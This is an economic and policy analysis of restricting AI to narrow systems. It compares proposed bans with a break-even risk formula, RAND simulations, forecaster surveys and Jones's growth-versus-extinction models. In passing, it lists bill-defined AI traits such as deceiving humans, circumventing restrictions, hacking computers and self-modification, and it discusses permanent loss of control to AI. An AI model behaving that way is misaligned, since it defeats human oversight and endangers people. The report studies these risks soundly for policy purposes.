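# Restricting AI to Narrow Systems: Weighing the Benefits Forgone Against the Risk Removed

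## What a narrow-only policy is and how to set up the comparison

A narrow-only policy on artificial intelligence is a temporary or permanent rule that allows specialised AI systems but forbids developing or deploying general ones beyond a stated line. Supporters fear that general AI could cause a global catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. Opponents point to the benefits it might bring. When two members of the US Congress announced a bill of this kind in September 2026, ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank for technology policy, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, advance research and lower costs for families. Both sides can be right, so the policy question is how much benefit the rule gives up and how much risk it removes.

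A narrow AI system is built for one domain or task, such as predicting protein structures, and cannot take on arbitrary work. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) adds a practical test: a narrow system needs retraining before it can do a new task. General AI can do most kinds of intellectual work. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are general, since the same system drafts contracts, writes software and answers medical questions. These systems increasingly work as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. Superintelligence is general AI that far exceeds human ability.

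### Where the proposals draw the line

Three proposals turn these definitions into rules in different ways. Aguirre's essay argues for stopping short of AI that could replace people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The institute is a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass Congress.

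| Proposal | Forbids | Permits | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above top human level | "Tool AI" that people can control | Science and government can handle stronger systems, and humanity as a whole decides to build them |
| Scher and colleagues | New training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | AI already in use, and smaller training runs (with approval above 10²²) | Superintelligence no longer poses catastrophic risks, possibly after decades |
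| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and any system with a listed "precursor" trait; for a time, work on systems of 10²⁵ or more training operations | Other AI now, and advanced AI with a federal charter later | The ban has no end date; the pause ends once a new department has staff and rules |

Generality is hard to measure, and none of the three relies on it alone to draw the line. Aguirre would restrict systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would permit a system that can do almost any intellectual task but needs constant human oversight, and also an autonomous system with a limited scope. Tool AI is therefore a wider category than narrow AI. To enforce this, he proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, along with strict liability (the developer pays for harm even without fault) for systems that combine all three properties.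 Developers of more limited systems would get a safe harbour from that liability.

Scher and colleagues' draft sets its limits by the number of elementary calculations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, used to train an AI system. This total is a rough guide to how capable the system will be, and inspectors can check it because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft would also bar anyone from keeping more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. But a count of operations does not measure generality. The draft would ban a single-purpose scientific model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, yet require no permission for a small chatbot trained with fewer than 10²². The count also becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time, because better algorithms and data produce more capable systems from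 the same amount of computation. The draft therefore restricts research into algorithms as well.

The US bill defines superintelligence mainly by capability. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used "match or exceed", while press accounts of the introduced bill use only "exceed". The earlier wording is much broader because it would also have covered a system only as good as a person at a broad range of work.

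The bill's list of precursor traits extends the ban to systems short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical opinion piece, quotes the definition of a precursor trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and any one of them makes a system illegal. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development. Another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. None of these traits requires a system to be general. A specialised biology model that helped its user design a pathogen would be narrow AI by any ordinary definition,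 but the weapons trait could still apply to it.

The *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, would also regulate AI by capability, prohibiting superintelligence and monitoring and restricting its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

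DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese general-purpose model, illustrates how much the choice of line matters. Training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty draft would ban a new training run of that size. The run would fall below the threshold for the US pause, though the precursor list might still cover the resulting system. Under Aguirre's definition, whether the system was restricted would depend on how capable and independent it was.

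### Permanent bans, conditional bans and rollbacks

How long a restriction lasts matters as much as what it prohibits. The US bill's ban on superintelligence is permanent unless a later Congress repeals it; no finding about safety would lift it. Scher and colleagues propose a ban that lasts until a condition is met, and they cite a public statement from late 2025 that asked for "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Aguirre's position is also conditional. The US bill's pause on advanced AI ends once a department is operating with rules in place, which could happen within a few years whether or not anyone had learned to make the technology safe.

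A rollback removes systems that people already use. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids one by stopping new training but letting current AI stay in service. People disagree about whether the US bill would cause one. Reason points out that the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, and that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the leading systems would already be illegal.

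Some evidence supports this reading. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But that is far from all of the work, and a court might decide that the trait requires more. The rest of the bill also fits poorly with a rollback. It sets up charters for companies that build advanced AI, which would have little purpose if every leading system were illegal, and Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI. The text seems to leave the matter to whoever enforces it. The answer matters for the comparison with going ahead, because a rollback would give up benefits that people have now as well as those they hope for.

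### The break-even formula

Weighing forgone benefits against avoided risk requires measuring both on the same scale. The usual tool is expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A lottery ticket that pays $500 one time in a hundred has an expected value of $5. The same arithmetic applies to whole futures if one is willing to assign a number to how good each would be.

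Catastrophe needs a definition too. Scher and colleagues distinguish disasters that humanity could probably survive, such as mass unemployment, wars or engineered pandemics, from a permanent loss of control to AI systems, which they think would plausibly end in extinction. The formula below deals with outcomes as final as extinction and gives the world that follows a value of zero. It uses these quantities:

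- V₀ is the value of a world with no further AI, and VG is the value of a world in which general AI goes well.
- f, the narrow share, is the fraction of the gain from V₀ to VG that narrow AI would deliver by itself.
- VN is the value of a world with narrow AI only, so VN = V₀ + f(VG − V₀).
- p, the catastrophe risk, is the total probability of catastrophe if general AI goes ahead.
- q, the residual risk, is the total probability of catastrophe that remains under a narrow-only policy.

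Going ahead yields VG with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − p)VG. Staying narrow has an expected value of (1 − q)VN. Staying narrow is the better choice when (1 − q)VN is greater than (1 − p)VG, and solving for p gives the break-even risk:

p* = 1 − (1 − q) × VN / VG

If the true catastrophe risk is above p*, staying narrow has the higher expected value. If it is below, going ahead does.

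Suppose that VG is 100, V₀ is 70 and q is 2%. If narrow AI would deliver half of the gain (f = 0.5), VN is 85 and p* is 1 − 0.98 × 0.85, or 16.7%. If it would deliver nine-tenths (f = 0.9), VN is 97 and p* falls to 4.9%. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%, which is between the two thresholds. With p at 10%, going ahead is worth 90, while staying narrow is worth 83.3 if f is 0.5 and 95.1 if f is 0.9. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they differ on how much of the gain narrow AI would deliver.

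Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, comparing AI with the nuclear industry, where governments impose strict protections against far smaller risks. With the numbers above, their conclusion follows only if f is greater than about 0.73. Someone who shares the conclusion but expects less from narrow AI must believe that general AI would add less to human welfare than the example assumes, that extinction should have a value below zero, or that expected value is the wrong rule for such a large gamble.

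The threshold, p* = (1 − VN/VG) + q × VN/VG, has two parts. The first is the share of value that the policy gives up, and the second is the risk that it fails to remove. At f = 0.5, the forgone benefit accounts for 15 of the 16.7 percentage points. At f = 0.9, it accounts for only 3 of the 4.9, and the rest is residual risk. Even if narrow AI could deliver everything (f = 1), p* would still be 2%, because a policy that gives up no value is worth having only if it lowers the risk.

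These numbers are all illustrative, since nobody has measured V₀ or f. A V₀ of 70 assumes that the world without further AI already has most of the value that the best AI could bring. Someone who expects general AI to end most disease and poverty would set V₀ far lower. With V₀ at 20 and f at 0.5, p* rises to 41.2%. Each input is examined below, starting with f, where Aguirre thinks the loss would be small.

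The formula can also account for some of the complications above. A rollback lowers VN by whatever the withdrawn systems were worth. If that is 2 points on the scale, p* at f = 0.5 rises from 16.7% to 18.7%, the same effect as cutting f to about 0.43. If a catastrophe leaves something behind, the aftermath gets a positive value. If survivors kept a world worth 20, p* at f = 0.5 would be 20.4%. The formula assumes that the restriction holds everywhere, which no country can secure by itself.

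Time is harder to fit in because p and q are totals, while many of the dangers in question have a yearly hazard, the probability that disaster strikes in a given year if it has not struck already. At a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6% over ten years and 26% over thirty, so an estimate of q means little without the number of years it covers.

A conditional ban postpones the benefits of general AI instead of cancelling them, so the world it leads to may be worth nearly as much as VG, minus the value lost to the delay. But its residual risk has to include both the hazards of every year of waiting and the danger that remains when general AI arrives. Suppose that VG is 100, that the delay reduces it by 5, and that those risks together come to 4%. The ban is then worth 0.96 × 95, or 91.2, so it beats going ahead at once if the immediate risk is above 8.8%.

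## How much of the benefit narrow systems would deliver, and how soon

In the running example, a 10% risk of catastrophe favours staying narrow only if the narrow share, f, is above about 0.73. Nobody can observe f because neither world exists yet, but simulations and expert forecasts give rough values for the part of the benefit that comes as income.

### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The most direct attempt to estimate this comes from RAND, a US research organisation. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) simulated an economy that limits AI to assisting people, which he calls Tool World, and one that lets AI work independently, which he calls Agent World. Both begin in 2025 with the same population, capital and technology. Output depends on capital, labour and technology. Technology improves as researchers find new ideas, which get harder to find as knowledge accumulates.

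In Tool World, AI never counts as labour. It affects the economy only by making each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, so a tool that helps a nurse or an accountant get through more work adds nothing to output directly.

In Agent World, AI agents can fully replace people in production and research. Each agent does the work of one to ten humans in production, or one to twenty in research. The number of agents grows with the stock of computing hardware, on which society spends between 0.3% and 10% of its output each year. After a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030, agents begin to multiply faster than the hardware does as computing gets cheaper. The size of the human population then no longer limits growth.

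Many of these quantities have no historical counterpart, so Sytsma used the model to run 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from their ranges.

| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean output in 2045 (no AI = 1) | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |

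A minority of runs with explosive growth pull up the Agent World averages. The number of agents that a given amount of computing could support mattered most. Growth barely improved in runs where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce, but in runs where they made up at least 90% of it, Agent World was growing more than 25 percentage points a year faster than Tool World by 2045.

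Tool World did better than Agent World in about 2% of runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs, agents were scarce and not much better than people. Sytsma's equation for research in Agent World also omits the boost that tools give human researchers, which probably explains how an economy with agents could do worse than one without them.

### The narrow share in RAND's numbers

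In Sytsma's results, narrow AI adds 0.03 to output in 2045 and general AI adds 2.68. He does not calculate f, but these figures imply that it is 0.03 / 2.68, or about 1%.

Extra income matters less to people as they get richer. This raises narrow systems' share of the benefit a little, because most of Agent World's gain goes to people who are already much better off. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption that corresponds to a risk aversion, γ, of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. The narrow share is then ln 1.03 / ln 3.68, or about 2%. If γ is 2, extra income loses value faster, and the share is (1 − 1/1.03) / (1 − 1/3.68), or 4%.

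These figures use mean output, which the explosive runs inflate. At the median growth rate, Agent World's output in 2045 is only about 1.7 times the no-AI level, and f measured in output rises from 1% to about 4%, which is still very low. With f at 1% in the running example, the break-even risk is 31%, so going ahead would be the better choice at a 10% risk.

### Why Aguirre expects to lose so little

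Aguirre reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. If humanity stopped short of uncontrollable general AI, he writes, "we may lose surprisingly little". He argues that people have only begun to use existing systems, and that some of the most capable systems are narrow and take little computation to train. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used to train the general model GPT-4. He adds that science already has plenty of scientists, who could do far more with better tools. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer, and considers this a real drawback.

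If "surprisingly little" means a tenth of the benefit, f is 0.9, about eighty times the RAND figure. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about what tools can do. Sytsma took his 10% to 90% range from studies in which AI raised productivity by 14% to 60% across many occupations, but he applied it to researchers alone. If tools raised every worker's productivity by 14% to 60%, with capital fixed and labour's share of output at Sytsma's 65%, output would rise by 9% to 36%. Adding this to the research effect and leaving Agent World unchanged gives an f of 5% to 15% measured in output, or 9% to 26% under logarithmic utility. This correction is crude and assumes that everyone adopts the tools, but it shows how much the 1% depends on applying the productivity gains only to researchers.

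Research and development accounted for only about 20% of the growth in US output per hour since 1988, according to *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by the research group Epoch AI. It attributes about half to businesses giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. AI tools used only in research would leave most of these sources of growth untouched. The 20% may be too low, because the benefits of research spread well beyond the firms that pay for it and are hard to trace.

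Sytsma's ceiling on research tools is also open to dispute. By Amdahl's law, if some fraction of a job has to stay human, speeding up the rest can multiply output by at most one divided by that fraction. *AI's most important number has never been measured*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this rule to knowledge work, where the gain is at most fivefold if a fifth of the work must stay human. Sytsma's upper limit of 1.9 times implies that researchers must still do more than half of the work themselves. The essay points out that existing estimates of the human fraction are based on how people spend their time now, which doesn't show the minimum the work requires.

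Sytsma and Aguirre also draw different lines, and neither matches a narrow-only policy. Sytsma draws his at autonomy. His Tool World allows a general chatbot as long as a person stays in charge of it, but not a self-driving lorry that replaces its driver, although the lorry is narrow. Aguirre would allow both. A strict narrow-only rule would allow the lorry but not the chatbot, so its f could be higher or lower than Tool World's, depending on whether specialised automation is worth more than general assistance.

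Specialised automation may be harder than it looks. Aguirre himself notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but automating it safely enough seems to require broad knowledge of the world. If many useful jobs are like this, a strict definition of narrowness would keep AI out of work it appears able to do.

Sytsma's assumption that agents are safe is the right one for estimating f, even though it might seem to explain the rest of the disagreement. VG is by definition the value of a world in which general AI goes well, so the danger belongs in p. Aguirre partly merges f and p when he argues that new medicines would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or social collapse. That is a reason to expect a high p, and using it to raise f as well would count the same danger twice.

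He also argues that if general AI has some enormous benefit that tools cannot match, humanity can wait until the technology is safe and "almost everyone" will still get the reward. The exceptions are the people who die during the wait. This argument would make f matter less under a conditional ban, but it does not raise f under a permanent one.

### What forecasters expect

Expert surveys offer another way to estimate f. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and others to forecast US growth under different speeds of AI progress. In the "slow" scenario, AI by 2030 is a capable assistant that can write a good literature review and complete half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the "rapid" scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

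The median economist forecast annual growth of 2.0% in 2050 in the slow scenario and 3.5% in the rapid one. The AI specialists, who worked in industry and policy, forecast 2.6% and 5.3%. Long-run forecasts by governments and private forecasters are typically about 1.7%. If that rate stands in for growth without further AI, AI adds 0.3 percentage points in the economists' slow scenario and 1.8 in their rapid one, so the slow scenario delivers 17% of the rapid scenario's gain. The share is 25% in the AI specialists' forecasts.

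| Basis of the estimate | Narrow share (f) | Break-even risk (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| Sytsma, output in 2045 | 1% | 31% |
| Sytsma, γ = 2 | 4% | 30% |
| Sytsma, with tools helping all workers | 5–15% | 30–27% |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 17% | 26% |
| Karger and colleagues, AI specialists | 25% | 24% |

The survey figures depend heavily on the assumed rate of growth without further AI. The economists' f would be 25% if that rate were 1.5%, and zero if it were 2.0%. The slow scenario is also an imperfect stand-in for narrow AI, because it includes a general assistant that a strict rule would forbid, so for income these figures may be too high.

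The size of the gain from general AI is just as uncertain. Karger and colleagues cite one projection that AI will add only 3.7% to US output by 2075, and another that gives roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The literature review in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls forecasts of output after general AI "radically assumption-sensitive". If the 3.7% projection is right, f matters little, because V₀ would be close to VG and a narrow-only policy would give up very little.

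### Health, knowledge and services

Narrow systems probably do better on some benefits other than income. In health, a specialised model can design molecules or read scans without being able to do anything else. Much of medical research is also physical work. Epoch AI judged that only six of the 14 tasks that make up a medical scientist's job could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Until robots can handle the laboratory work, the pace of experiments limits a general system's advantage over a good specialised one.

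The record of narrow systems in advancing knowledge is more mixed. AlphaFold, a narrow system, succeeded on a problem with a fixed form and plenty of data. In mathematics, the strongest recent results came from general models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. The model had already helped solve long-open problems. Services such as tutoring and everyday advice depend most on generality, because people value having one system that can handle whatever they bring to it. A strict narrow-only rule might preserve very little of the benefit from these services, while Aguirre's version would preserve a lot.

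No one has put defensible weights on these categories, but an example shows how the weights could affect f. If health made up half of general AI's total gain, and narrow systems could deliver 60% of the health gain and 15% of everything else, f would be about 0.38 and the break-even risk about 20%. For f to exceed 0.73, narrow systems would have to deliver a large share of the health gain, and health would have to make up most of the total.

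### Small losses early, large ones later

Giving up a benefit is a smaller loss if it would have arrived slowly anyway. New drugs need clinical trials whether a narrow or a general system designed them. Power stations and data centres take years to build. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues often cited electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity, and they expected firms to adopt AI unevenly too.

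Compounding widens the gap. An economy growing at 3.5% a year is about 8% larger after five years than one growing at 2.0%, and 34% larger after twenty. In most of Sytsma's runs, Agent World began to pull away only after 10 to 15 years. A five-year narrow-only policy would directly forgo little of that growth, but it could delay all the growth that followed.

Sytsma also calculated how much a planner would need in return for choosing Tool World, in safety or other benefits outside the model. He summed output from 2025 to 2045, discounted at 8% a year. A planner with little risk aversion (γ = 0.5) would need a 23% boost to Tool World's output, worth 2.8 times 2025 GDP. A highly risk-averse planner (γ = 10) would need a 10% boost, worth 1.2 times 2025 GDP. Risk aversion lowers the required boost because it gives less weight to the runs in which Agent World becomes extremely rich. The runs contain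 no catastrophes, so risk aversion here concerns uncertain growth, not extinction.

These sums look small beside a 3.68-fold increase in output because most of the increase comes late, when it is discounted most heavily. Tool World's average output in 2045 is only 28% of Agent World's, but over the two decades, after discounting, it delivers between 81% and 91% of the value. If the difference in growth continued after 2045, the required compensation would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP. The economist Charles Jones has modelled the separate question of how much risk of death people should accept for extra income of this size.

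Delaying the benefits also reduces their value. Sytsma estimated that bringing the takeoff forward by one year would be worth a median of 60% of one year's GDP at the same discount rate. The middle 90% of his runs ranged from 20% to 380%. At a 5% discount rate the median was 70%, and at 12% it was 40%.

He concluded that safety measures that delayed the takeoff by about two years would cost 1.2 times GDP, the compensation the most risk-averse planner would need for giving up agents through 2045. This compares a median across runs with the valuation of an extremely cautious planner. For the planner with γ = 0.5, the equivalent delay is nearly five years. Both figures assume that each year of delay costs the same, which is unlikely when growth is accelerating.

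### Benefits withdrawn as well as forgone

A strict narrow-only rule would immediately take general AI away from the more than a billion people who already use it, while most of the growth lost under the rule is still years away.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured part of what users would lose. In online experiments, they offered representative samples of US adults money to give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month. The average amount people required rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The median in March was $11.40, so a small group of users values these tools very highly, while most would give them up for little money. Multiplied by 115 million adult users, the average comes to $172 billion a year. By July 2026 the total had reached $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is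 generative AI worth?*, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

That is about 0.6% of US GDP. If welfare moves in step with national income, withdrawing the tools would lower welfare by about 0.4 points on the scale where V₀ is 70 and VG is 100. This small loss raises the break-even risk by about 0.4 percentage points. But at RAND's f of 1%, narrow AI adds only 0.3 points, so a strict rule would leave people slightly worse off than if AI had stopped improving. At the economists' 17%, narrow AI adds about 5 points, and the withdrawal makes little difference.

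The experiments measure only what individuals would need to be paid, so they miss much of the value to employers, which may be growing faster. General agents now do work that would have counted as a future benefit when Sytsma wrote. OpenAI says its September 2026 model fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data, and installs and tests software. It also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well AI can operate a computer, at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for an earlier model. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Imas concluded in March 2026 that revised national statistics showed signs of productivity gains from AI, but added that the evidence was not conclusive.

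The benefit forgone therefore depends heavily on whether a restriction freezes AI or rolls it back. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, a former DeepMind researcher, who thought that models of the GPT-4 generation were enough to power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained anything larger. If Webb is even partly right, a freeze like the one in Scher and colleagues' treaty draft, which leaves current models in service, would preserve much of AI's near-term benefit. A strict narrow-only rule would give up that growth too. It would also take more away from people the later it began, because they come to rely on general AI for more each year.

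## How much risk extra income and longer lives would justify

Sytsma's simulations contain no deaths, so they can show how much income a narrow-only policy gives up but not how much risk of death would justify giving it up. Comparing the two requires valuing life in terms of income. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) builds its model around such a value. Under US policy, preventing one expected death is worth about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, or about six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year.

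### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simple model, society can run an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. Society chooses only how many years, T, to run it. Consumption ends up e^(gT) times higher, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, he assumes that people face the whole risk on the first day and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption immediately and forever.

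Leaving the AI on for one more year adds a fraction g to consumption and puts a fraction δ of all future life at stake. If u(c) is the utility of consuming c, and u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, the AI should run until

u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today, and it rises as people get richer because each extra dollar matters less. Population size and the discount rate cancel out because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

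Suppose the AI brings 10% growth, five times the usual US rate, at a 1% risk of extinction per year. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10, and the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ. With log utility (γ = 1), consumption has to rise 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. If γ is 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years at a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years at a total risk of 2%.

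With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the AI should never run, whatever γ is. At the same growth rate under log utility, a yearly risk of about 1.7% is the point where the answer changes from running the AI for 40 years to never running it. Nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. Jones writes that his 1% and 2% are made up, and in SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from a Stanford economics institute, he cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions. He also suggests in the article that fast growth and high risk may go together, which would make it optimistic to assume 10% growth at a low yearly risk.

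### Why even infinite income is worth little

The large difference between γ = 1 and γ = 2 comes from the shape of the utility function. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and calibrates the function so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. If γ is 2, the utility of a year is then 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average. That gives 6 for an average American and 6.9 for someone who consumes ten times as much. Utility can't exceed 7 however high consumption rises, so extra income can raise the value of a year of life for an average American by at most a sixth.

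This limits the risk that income can justify. If a person's income would otherwise stay flat, then at γ = 2 it would have to rise permanently by 6.5% to justify a one-time 1% risk of immediate death. It would have to rise by 46% to justify a 5% risk, and triple to justify a 10% risk. No increase in income would justify a risk above 14.3%.

Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough rise in income can justify any risk short of certain death. The same person would accept a 10% risk for a 95% rise, and a 50% risk for a 400-fold rise. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that a large economic literature favours values of γ above 1.

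### A single gamble, with and without longer lives

A narrow-only rule is closer to Jones's second model, in which society adopts the AI for good or never does, and faces the whole risk once, at adoption. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which means an average lifespan of 100 years. Future welfare also loses 1% of its weight each year, after allowing for births. At γ = 2, and per person alive at the start, total welfare is

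7 / (0.01 + m) − 1 / (0.01 + m + g)

where m is yearly mortality. Without the AI this comes to 350 − 25, or 325. With 10% growth and the same mortality it is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. Adoption is worth the gamble if the risk is below 1 − 325/341.7, which is 4.9%. Infinite consumption removes the second term altogether and raises welfare only to 350, for a cut-off of 7.1%.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
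|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

The right-hand columns assume that AI also cuts yearly mortality from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live 200 years on average. At γ = 2 this raises the cut-off from 4.9% to 29%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the longer lives, since the cut-off would be 26% if mortality halved and growth stayed at 2%.

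Jones writes that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person's chance of surviving T years in the simple model is e^(−(δ+m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters. An AI that adds half a percentage point of yearly extinction risk and removes half a percentage point of yearly mortality leaves life expectancy unchanged. Extra years also don't lose value the way extra dollars do, because each one brings a full year's utility. With the 1% discount, a lifespan of 100 years counts as 50 and one of 200 years as 67. A person comparing these two values would accept a risk of up to 25%, the floor that the cut-offs approach as γ rises. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, an essay for effective altruists, also calculates 25%.

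The assumption that mortality halves on the day of adoption is generous, though. If mortality halved only after twenty years of laboratory work and clinical trials, the 29% would become about 23%.

### Applying the cut-offs to a narrow-only rule

These cut-offs compare advanced AI with no further AI, so in the terms of the break-even formula each one equals 1 − V₀/VG. A narrow-only policy gives up less, because it keeps the fraction f of the gain. If the policy removes all the risk (q = 0), the break-even risk is

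p* = (1 − f) × cut-off

If f is 0.5 and γ is 2, the 4.9% for income alone falls to about 2.4%, and the 29% with halved mortality falls to 14.5%. A residual risk of 2% would raise these figures to 4.4% and 16.2%.

In the running example, V₀ is 70, which implies a cut-off of 30%, almost exactly Jones's figure for γ = 2 with doubled lifespans. If general AI brought only income, V₀ would be about 95. Deriving a 31% break-even risk from Sytsma's output figures therefore amounts to valuing extra income as highly as an extra century of life. If Sytsma's average growth rates lasted forever, Jones's formula would give a break-even risk of 3.6% at γ = 2 and 21% with log utility.

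In this formula, f is the narrow tools' share of the welfare gain, which can differ greatly from their share of the extra GDP. Suppose that narrow tools raised growth from 2% to 4%, and general AI would raise it to 10%. After twenty years, the tools would have delivered 12% of the extra output. But early gains matter most when utility has a ceiling, as it does at γ = 2, so there the tools deliver half of the welfare gain. With log utility they deliver a quarter. Using 12% for f at γ = 2 would give a break-even risk of 4.3% instead of 2.4%.

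Health matters even more than the choice between GDP and welfare. At γ = 2, halving mortality accounts for about 85% of the total gain in Jones's most favourable case with 10% growth. If specialised medical AI alone could halve mortality, f would be 0.85 and the break-even risk would fall from 29% to about 4%. If narrow systems could deliver all of the growth but none of the longer lives, f would be about 0.13 and the break-even risk 25%. The earlier illustration assumed that health made up half of the total gain, which gave an f of 0.38. Raising health's share to 85% gives an f of 0.53 and a break-even risk of about 14%. The case for a narrow-only rule therefore depends more on how far specialised biology models could lengthen lives than on how much tools would raise office productivity.

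### What a percentage point of risk is worth in money

The $10 million figure is a value of a statistical life, the amount people or governments pay to prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people each paid $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $10 million and prevent one death on average. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied this value to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to each person. US GDP per head is about $85,000, so that is about 1.2 years of GDP per head.

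Sytsma's planner would need compensation of 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to give up agents, which at this price equals about 1 to 2.4 percentage points of risk. On these numbers, restricting AI to tools until 2045 is worthwhile if it lowers the total risk of death by at least that much, for example from 10% to 7.5%. Because the test depends on the difference between p and q, a rule that left most of the danger in place could fail it even if p were high.

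The conversion is rough, and several of its assumptions favour the restriction. Sytsma's sums discount late growth heavily and stop in 2045. His higher range, which assumes the difference in growth continues after that, is about 2 to 6.5 points. The timing of the danger also matters. Jones points out that a 40-year-old who faces the risk in ten years will have only 30 years left to lose, worth $7.5 million. Discounted at 1% a year, avoiding a 1% risk is then worth about $68,000 today, and Sytsma's lower range becomes 1.5 to 3.5 points.

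The $10 million price comes from decisions about small risks, and extinction is a large one. As the gamble at γ = 2 showed, the income people need in return for a risk grows faster than the risk. The simple price of six years' consumption per year of life works well for a 1% risk, giving a 6% rise in income against the true 6.5%. For a 5% risk it gives 30% against 46%, and for a 15% risk it gives a finite sum when no sum would be enough. The conversion is reasonable for risks of one or two percentage points, but at six points it overstates the risk that extra income can justify.

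The calculation also uses American figures throughout. An American rule would give up American growth, but extinction would kill everyone, and the calculation leaves out what the other 95% of humanity would pay to avoid it.

People's behavior in an emergency suggests a lower price. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. That is roughly 13% of a year's GDP per percentage point of risk, about a ninth of the official price. At the pandemic rate, Sytsma's range would be 9 to 21 points. The comparison is loose because the lost output did not prevent every death, Covid-19 mostly killed people with fewer years left to live, and Jones doubts that 4% was the right amount.

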